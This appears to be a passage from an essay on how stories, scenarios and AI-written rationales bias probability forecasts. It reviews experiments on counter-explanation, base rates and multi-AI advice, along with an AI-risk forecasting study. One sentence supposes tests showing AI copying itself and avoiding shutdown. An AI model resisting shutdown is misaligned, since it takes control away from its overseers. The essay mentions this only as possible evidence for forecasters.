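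The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls involving 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute the changes in their forecasts to arguments made during the project.

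In percentage points, only the concerned group's estimate changed noticeably. In odds, the two changes were more similar, with the sceptics' estimate rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. But the concerned group's odds were still about 210 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 330 times at the start.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The Institute found that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

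Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for needing them. A third noted that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. Under that claim, safety is the outcome that depends on a long chain of steps, as in the calculation with eight safeguards.

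Events might persuade the sceptics, though arguments haven't. Many would raise their estimates if tests showed that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the Institute calculated that learning the answer to even one of the best questions due to be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

### Which direction is the error?

A story that raises someone's estimate makes it less accurate only if the estimate was already high enough. Most people have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers,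 the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

*AI 2027* has done well by comparison. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90% and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion annualised for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

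Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have changed their forecasts in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario had not projected for another five months. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance by then. They all now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. Marcus's prediction that the scenario was too early "by years if not decades" looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

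A reader whom *AI 2027* persuaded to expect faster progress probably ended up closer to the truth. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a milestone whose true chance is 40%, and the story moves her to 30%. The part of her expected Brier score due to this error falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The story could still have distorted her judgment if she moved because the scenes were gripping and not because of the evidence. In that case she improved by luck, and the same 20-point shift would move another reader from the correct 40% to 60%.

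Forecasters have been too low about some AI developments, but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. A vivid story about mass unemployment in 2026 would have made their forecasts worse. Alexander adds that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

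Being wrong about the speed of AI progress is also different from being wrong about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Faster progress is evidence against some of the sceptics' views, such as their median date of 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction, or whether society will respond in time.

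The early part of a story can still be evidence about the later part if both have the same cause. In the example where all eight steps depend on a burst of AI research, seeing the first step happen proves that the burst has come. The chance of the other seven all happening then rises to 0.5⁷, or one in 128. If the steps were independent, as Marcus assumed, seeing the first would not change the chance of the rest. How much the record of *AI 2027* should worry a reader about its dark ending therefore depends on how closely she thinks fast progress and loss of control are linked, and she can't learn that from the record so far.

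Researchers could measure distortion without knowing the true risk, with the method used in the firefighter experiments. *AI 2027* has two endings that start from roughly the same premises. If researchers chose at random which ending each reader saw, and told readers so, any lasting gap between the two groups' estimates would be distortion. A language model could write hundreds of such pairs, so researchers could test whether the result holds beyond one unusually well-written story.

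## Does showing the case for other outcomes remove the effect?

The best-tested remedy for the explanation effect is counter-explanation, in which a person who has explained one outcome then explains how a different one could happen. If the importer had written about how a strike might start, she would then write about how the union and the employers might settle.

Anderson tested this with the firefighter task in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories* (1982). Litchfield and Fan describe the experiment in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (2007). Some people explained one relationship between risk-taking and success, learned that the records were made up, and then explained the opposite relationship. This significantly reduced the bias, though people still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Anderson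 also asked some people to describe both relationships before they saw any records, which worked equally well.

In two experiments, getting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected more of their bias than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984, *Considering the opposite*). One experiment examined how people judge new evidence about social issues, and the other examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing different to do.

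### Why one alternative can be enough

After explaining both a strike and a settlement, the importer might average the forecasts that each explanation would lead her to make. She might be so unsure that she picks the middle of the scale. Or she might realise that the outcome is less predictable than she thought and start to imagine further possibilities, such as a lockout. When a question has only two outcomes, these three accounts predict much the same answer, so Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two.

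In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter whose records showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Most then explained why risk-taking might help, why it might harm, or why it might make no difference, and some also explained a second of these relationships. All 307 then rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

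Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.2. Those who explained a single relationship averaged 5.9 if it was negative, 8.1 if it was "no relationship" and 10.1 if it was positive. Every group that explained two relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the students who explained nothing. If their ratings had fallen midway between the two single-explanation averages, students who explained "negative" and "none" would have averaged about 7.0, and those who explained "positive" and "none" about 9.1.

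Mere uncertainty doesn't explain the results either, because these students' ratings were significantly above the midpoint of 7 and they were as confident as everyone else. When they gave reasons for their ratings, they mentioned other relationships as often as the ones they had explained. Hirt and Markman expected this if explaining a second relationship leads people to imagine others.

In the second study, 548 students considered an upcoming football game between two fictional schools. Students who explained how one team might win convincingly came to favour that team, but the effect disappeared if they also explained how the same team might win narrowly. The facts they remembered still favoured that team. Counter-explanation therefore can't work only by making reasons for the other side easier to recall, which is how the availability heuristic would explain it.

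Surprisingly, a second story about the same winner helped as much as one about the other team. The instructions may have contributed, because the researchers reminded students before the second explanation that nobody yet knew the result. Students who wrote only one explanation did maths problems instead and apparently got no such reminder.

The third study is more convincing, because a second explanation sometimes failed to counter the effect. Early in the 1993 season, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division. Most had first explained how the Expos might win, and some had then explained how another team might.

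| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos winning | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team, and fans expected them to finish last. Explaining how they might win did not significantly lower the estimate for the Expos. Litchfield and Fan cite a 2004 experiment that also found the alternative has to be plausible. At Port Ellery, a story in which the employers suddenly grant the union everything it wants might leave the importer as sure of a strike as before.

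The fans also predicted where each team would finish. Those who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team significantly higher. Instead, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. They gave the Phillies an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.2 among fans who explained only the Expos. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. An account of a settlement might similarly remind the importer of a lockout that neither story mentions.

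Each group had only about 19 fans, but the 23-point rise after explaining the Expos is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001). Explaining the Expos had less effect on fans who knew more about baseball, whereas scenarios swayed Tetlock's specialists more than they swayed people outside their field.

Removing the explanation effect did not make the estimates accurate. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies at least 46%, the other five teams would have shared at most 8%, although fans considered four of them fairly plausible winners. Asking only about the Expos had probably raised everyone's estimate, and a second explanation lowered estimates only to that inflated level.

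### Asking for too many alternatives

Considering many alternatives can be less effective than considering a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), when they tried to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told most of them that one side had won, and asked what probability they would have given that result beforehand.

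| What the students knew and did | Average probability of the result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result | 58% |
| Knew it and listed two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew it and tried to list ten | 68% |

Students who tried to list ten alternatives found it hard and managed almost nine on average. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended differently in only a few ways. The harder students found the task, the higher the probability they gave, with a correlation of 0.78. Listing two alternatives seemed to help a little, but the drop in probability from 58% to 54% was not significant in groups of about 20.

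How hard it feels to think of alternatives seems to matter separately from the alternatives themselves. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely than people who did not. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either 4 or 12 ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

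*Belief Perseverance* (2010) reports the same pattern in beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is discredited, as in the firefighter experiments. After debriefing, people who had listed many reasons for an alternative outcome believed more firmly in the outcome they had originally read about. In a second experiment, people listed reasons for the original outcome. Those who listed many showed no perseverance and rated that outcome less likely than those who listed few. So asking the importer for ten reasons why there will be a strike might lower her estimate, and asking for ten reasons why there won't might raise it.

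All these people were judging outcomes they had already been told about, whereas the importer is looking ahead. The results still suggest that a forecasting platform should ask readers for one or two plausible alternatives rather than a long list.

### When somebody else writes the other side

In most of these experiments, people had to think of the alternative themselves. A language model could instead give the importer a finished argument for a settlement alongside the story of a strike. This would turn a one-sided rationale, which argues only for an outcome, into a two-sided one, which argues for and against it.

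Lord and colleagues offer some evidence that presenting the other side can work. In one version of their experiments, giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable corrected the bias better than an appeal to fairness, as did telling people to consider the opposite. People who saw model-written arguments for both sides gave plausibility ratings about halfway between those of people who saw only one side or the other. Most people also lowered their estimates of AI risk in the poll round that listed counterarguments. But students who read best-case and worst-case scenarios forecast demand less accurately than students who read neither.

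Reading an alternative explanation could be less effective than writing one. Explaining how a second team could win seems to have helped the baseball fans because it led them to think about a third. A reader given two finished stories may consider only those two outcomes. Researchers could test this by asking readers to list other possible outcomes as well as give a probability.

A reader can see ten alternatives without struggling to invent any, so she might have less reason than a writer to conclude that alternatives are scarce. But the struggle is sometimes a sign that an outcome is unlikely. The fans probably found it hard to explain how the Marlins could win because the Marlins were very unlikely to win. A language model could write a smooth account of a Marlins victory, and a reader who found it plausible might lower her estimate for the Expos without good reason.

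Arguing against a forecast can also weaken the influence of the number itself. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less drawn towards a figure they were given if they listed arguments against it. This helps if the figure is arbitrary, but if it is a good forecast of 30%, the importer may move away from it towards her own less accurate guess.

More explanations may also make people too sure that they know enough. Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why employees at a fast-food chain were stealing food. Giving more than one explanation made people more willing to delay acting while they looked for information. But Litchfield and Fan also found signs that people with several good explanations feel less need for more data.

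### Balanced arguments about unlikely events

A two-sided rationale often gives each side about the same space. This suits a forecast near 50%, but it can make an unlikely event seem much more probable than it is.

Support theory, in which a person's probability for an outcome is its share of the total support, can illustrate the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that a fire closes Port Ellery next year. The importer accepts this, so she starts with 3 units of support for a fire and 97 for no fire. Suppose also that a well-written paragraph adds 10 units to whichever side it argues for, even though the forecast already accounts for everything in it. If she reads only the paragraph about how a fire could start, her probability rises to 13/(13 + 97), or 11.8%. If she also reads a paragraph on why there will probably be no fire, it falls only to 13/(13 + 107), or 10.8%.

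The same calculation for other forecasts gives these results.

| Forecast | After one paragraph in favour | After one paragraph on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| 3% | 11.8% | 10.8% |

The opposing paragraph removes all the distortion for a 50% forecast, about half of it for a 30% forecast, and about a ninth of it for a 3% forecast. To bring the importer back to 3%, it would have to add 323 units of support, about 32 times as many as the paragraph in favour adds.

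The remaining error of 7.8 points adds only 0.006 to her expected Brier score, but it could still be expensive. Suppose a fire would cost her $10 million and she can insure against the whole loss for $1 million. The insurance is worth buying if the probability of a fire is above 10%, so she should not buy it at 3%. If she thinks the probability is 10.8%, she buys it and spends $1 million to avoid an expected loss of $300,000.

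A forecast of 97% has the same problem in reverse. In this calculation, a paragraph on each side would lower it to 89.2%.

Readers may not add up arguments in this way, and the 10 units are invented. A reader who starts at 3% and finds two new opposing arguments equally strong should stay at 3%. She goes wrong if she treats the two paragraphs as all the evidence. The main reason not to expect a fire, that fires rarely close ports, fits in one short sentence, while an account of how a fire could start can fill a page.

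The baseball study is somewhat encouraging, because plausible alternatives worked well and "no fire" is extremely plausible. But fans who hadn't explained any outcome already gave the Expos a 46% chance, so the study doesn't show whether an opposing case can bring someone's estimate back down to 3%.

### Advice from several AI systems

The importer could ask several systems for forecasts and see whether they disagree, instead of asking one system to argue both sides. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this kind of advice with 348 online workers. Each worker judged 50 cases of one type, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, read predictions from one, three or five AIs with explanations written by GPT-4o,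 and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

People with three AIs did better than people with one on two of the three tasks. Their average accuracy was 73.7% compared with 70.6% for incomes, and their median accuracy was 68% compared with 64% for dating. People with five AIs did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

People used the AIs very differently depending on whether the AIs agreed. The table covers cases in which a person with three AIs first gave an answer that differed from the majority's.

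| | All three AIs agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: income | 21% | 60% |
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: dating | 32% | 65% |
| Switched to the correct answer when the majority was right: income | 90% | 46% |
| Switched to the correct answer when the majority was right: reoffending | 54% | 31% |
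| Switched to the correct answer when the majority was right: dating | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting AI therefore made people more likely to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. Unanimous advice raised people's confidence, and split advice lowered it. With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. When the five split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task.

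Tsuchiya and Baba attribute these results partly to pressure to conform and partly to people treating the AIs' predictions as votes. Some deference to a unanimous panel is reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, then when all three agree they are right with probability

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single AI. People should therefore be much more willing to follow a unanimous panel than a split one.

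People with three or five AIs also reported feeling little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In addition, the researchers did not control when the AIs agreed. All three may have been wrong mainly in cases where the facts suggested the wrong answer, and a person who got such a case right at first may have been guessing.

The 93% figure depends on the AIs making different mistakes. If they always made the same ones, they would always agree and be right only 70% of the time. The AIs in this experiment were decision trees, simple sets of branching rules, that all learned from the same kind of records, so their mistakes were probably related. Chatbots that read the same news may also make related mistakes, so three matching forecasts of a strike may be little more reliable than one.

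If one of the three systems forecasts a settlement instead, she gets an alternative with reasons, which the system didn't produce merely because someone asked for the other side. Separate forecasts may also mislead readers less about unlikely events than a two-sided rationale does. Three good systems asked about a fire at the port would probably all put the chance at around 3%, and none would need to make the case for a fire as long as the case against it.

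## Do numbers, base rates, order or warnings help?

A forecasting platform could also keep the story but list every outcome with a probability, put the base rate first, ask readers for their own estimate before showing them anything, or warn them that a machine wrote the text. Researchers have tested similar versions of each of these measures, but mostly with medical choices, exam questions and puzzles.

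### Listing every outcome

According to support theory, a story about a strike should raise the importer's estimate less if she also sees a list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 100%, because the list reminds her of alternatives such as a lockout.

In the closest test, Cohen and colleagues gave some students the AI's probability for every possible answer. On the visual puzzles, these students got 60.5% right, the highest score of any group. The other groups with AI support got at least 53.5%, and the differences were not significant. When the AI was wrong, the students who saw the probabilities answered correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for students who read its explanations, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). On the LSAT questions, they got 47.0% right, no better than students who saw only the AI's answer.

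All these students could already see every possible answer, so the experiments tested the effect of the probabilities, not the effect of reminding people of outcomes they hadn't considered. The importer may never have thought of a lockout, and reminding her of it is probably the main use of a list. No experiment seems to have tested such reminders on readers of forecasts.

A list can also mislead. People judged a cause more important when a fault tree split it into two branches, so a list with three kinds of strike and a single line for "no strike" could raise the importer's estimate. Giving her a finished list is probably safer than asking her to work out the details. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about professional sports games. Those who predicted details, such as how many hits each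 baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win.

### Base rates and the order of the page

A base rate stated in prose may not be enough to offset the influence of a story. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, prospective jurors and airport travellers imagined having angina and chose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty. They saw the cure rates for both treatments and read anecdotes from patients. When the cure rates appeared in prose, 41% chose bypass if the mix of successes and failures in the anecdotes matched the rates, but only 20% did if it didn't.

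The anecdotes made no significant difference (38% against 44%) when the researchers added a quiz and a pictograph of the rates. In a second study, the quiz did not help, but the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%. For the importer, a pictograph of the strike record at Port Ellery could be a row of eleven squares with two coloured red.

However, the 30% forecast already takes that record into account. If she sees a base rate of 18% beside a forecast of 30% and settles on 24%, she counts the record twice. The angina studies can't show whether readers would do this, because their participants chose between treatments and never saw a forecast that already included the base rate.

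In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) found that more numerate people relied more on a stated likelihood, while less numerate people focused on the narrative. Adding numbers may therefore be less useful to less numerate readers, who are more easily swayed by stories.

The evidence on order is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after background information, then estimated the true value. On average, the estimates were 51% of the way from that number to the true value when people saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it afterwards. The number therefore influenced estimates more when it came first, which would help the importer if it is a good forecast. But Krosnick, Li and Lehman found in 1990 that people gave a base rate more weight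 when it came after the case description. Neither experiment paired a forecast with a causal story, so the best place for the base rate is still uncertain.

### Estimating before reading

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people use an AI's advice better if they can't see it immediately. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others first had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

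| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an answer, a wait or a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes but no more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who faced an obstacle found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice at once. The three kinds of obstacle did not differ significantly, so answering before seeing the advice may be no better than waiting for it.

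Some evidence also suggests that forming an early opinion protects people from the explanation effect. *Social Prediction and the “Allegiance Bias”* (Markman and Hirt, 2002) describes a 1983 study in which people read about a coming football game and then explained how one team might win. Those who had formed an impression of the game while reading showed little explanation effect, although they still remembered more facts favouring the team whose win they had explained. A 1985 study found this resistance only among people who knew football well and had information that fitted easily with what they knew.

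The early opinion may be wrong, though. Markman and Hirt asked 150 students about a game between Notre Dame and Miami. Explaining a win for one team swayed neutral students, but fans favoured their own team whichever win they explained.

Making their own estimate first also doesn't stop people from moving towards an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments, then saw an AI's, and on average moved about halfway towards it. If the importer starts at 50% and moves halfway to a sound forecast of 30%, she ends up at 40%, which is still 10 points too high.

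Recording a reader's estimates could still show her how the story changed them. A platform could ask for her probability before she sees anything, after she sees the forecast number, and after she reads the rationale. When Cohen and colleagues used these stages with their visual puzzles, the explanation raised students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without making them more accurate. Nobody seems to have tried this sequence with a probabilistic forecast.

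### How sure the text sounds

One sentence about certainty can change how people respond to the same reasons. Sun, Wei and colleagues (*Seeing the Reasoning*, 2026) gave 68 people factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, along with an AI's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning either was sound or contained a planted error, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or neither.

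| | Confident sentence | No such sentence | Doubtful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

People accepted 94% of answers that came with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. This 8-point difference was smaller than the 12-point difference between answers with a confident sentence and those with a doubtful one. The researchers attached both kinds of sentence to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so the sentences were no guide to the quality of the reasoning, but participants could not have known this. In the researchers' example, the AI's answer is right even when its reasoning is wrong, so rejecting it was a mistake.

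In Sun and colleagues' experiment, acceptance did not differ significantly whether the reasoning appeared at once (89%), after a short delay (95%) or when people clicked a button (88%). With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. Everyone also saw the AI's answer from the start, whereas the delays in the meal experiment held back the answer as well.

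These results suggest matching the wording to the model's confidence, which was associated with better-calibrated judgments in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The developer would have to build this in, because typical users can't access a model's internal probabilities, as *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* notes. No experiment seems to have tested matched wording on readers of forecasts.

In a forecast, "I am confident" beside a 30% chance of a strike could mean that the forecaster trusts the 30% or that she expects a strike. A range is clearer. If five runs of a system gave answers between 20% and 40%, the platform could print that range beside the median.

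### Warnings and labels

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three changes to an AI's advice with 400 people. The first added a disclaimer telling people to verify the information, the second highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, and the third removed the answer but left the reasoning, so people had to work out the answer themselves. Everyone first answered two LSAT questions and two questions about the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, then saw advice and answered again.

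The table shows how often people followed the advice on LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made twelve such comparisons across both tasks and gave everyone the same two LSAT questions. In the jar task, where people estimated a number as the importer does, none of the changes improved the ratio. The disclaimer made people shift their estimates less towards the advice, but it didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

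Highlighting made people more cautious about all advice. Based on the LSAT figures, highlighting would improve their choices only if the AI were wrong in more than about 44% of the cases where they disagreed with it. A good forecaster would probably be wrong less often than that when disagreeing with an amateur. Readers may also mistake an unusual word for a doubtful claim.

The disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice, while highlighting made them spend significantly longer on it. Removing the answer nearly doubled the relative time they spent on advice about the jars. People also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. Bo and colleagues warn that readers may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

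Labels that identify text as machine-written have a similar drawback. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies in which such labels lowered trust. If the forecast is better than the importer's own guess, a label that leads her to use her guess instead will make her less accurate. The same label on every forecast can't help her tell good forecasts from bad ones. No experiment seems to have tested how these labels affect the way people read a probability.

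### Shorter rationales

Shorter explanations may prevent some of the unjustified confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found among readers of longer ones. Marusich and colleagues note that limiting the length of model-written text can make it less persuasive.

A story's emotional content may matter more than its length. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a review of ways to explain medical risks, describes a study that varied the emotion and richness of stories about vaccination. Highly emotional stories had more effect on perceived risk, but richer ones did not. An editor shortening a story about a strike might therefore cut the description of frightened families before the dates of the talks.

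A strict length limit could also remove the base rate or the reasons the event might not happen. The explanations that helped students most on the LSAT were short but covered every answer. No experiment seems to have varied the length of a rationale shown beside a forecast.

### One forecast laid out in three ways

Suppose the forecaster also estimates the chance that the employers at Port Ellery will lock out the dockworkers before 30 June 2027, without a strike first. She could publish only the number.

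> Lockout at Port Ellery before 30 June 2027: 12%.

She could add a one-sided story.

> Lockout at Port Ellery before 30 June 2027: 12%. The contract lapses on 31 March with no agreement on automated cranes. The employers fear a strike in the busiest weeks of spring and decide to act first. On 6 April they close the gates and turn away the morning shift.

Or she could start with the base rate, list the outcomes, and give short reasons on both sides.

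> | What happens first, by 30 June 2027 | Last 11 rounds | Forecast |
> |---|---|---|
> | New contract | 6 | 38% |
> | Extension of the old contract | 2 | 20% |
> | Strike | 2 | 30% |
> | Lockout | 1 | 12% |
> | Total | 11 | 100% |
>
> The employers locked the dockworkers out in 1 of the last 11 contract rounds (9%), and the 12% forecast already takes this into account. The union has voted to authorise a strike, so the employers may lock the workers out first. But a lockout would cost the employers their port fees, and talks resume in February.

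An importer who saw only the 12% figure might not book space through another port, because it is below her 20% threshold. She would see from the table that a strike or a lockout closes the port in 42% of cases, so she should book. If the forecasts are sound and she reads the table, this advantage follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment.

The story could raise her estimate of a lockout. If it added the same 10 units of support as the paragraph about a fire, her estimate would rise from 12% to 20% (22/110). Experiments on explanations and scenarios support the direction of this change, but the 10 units are invented, and nobody has measured the effect of such a story when it appears beside a stated probability.

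Experiments on support theory and counter-explanation indirectly support including the list and the reason against a lockout. The angina studies indirectly support showing past rounds as a picture, and suggest that it would work better than the sentence and table used here. Putting the base rate first and limiting each side to one sentence are conjecture, as is the hope that the note about the base rate will stop readers from averaging 9% and 12%. The platform could also ask the importer for her own estimate before showing her any of this, which has some support from the meal and football experiments but none from experiments on forecasts. No experiment seems to have compared the three layouts.
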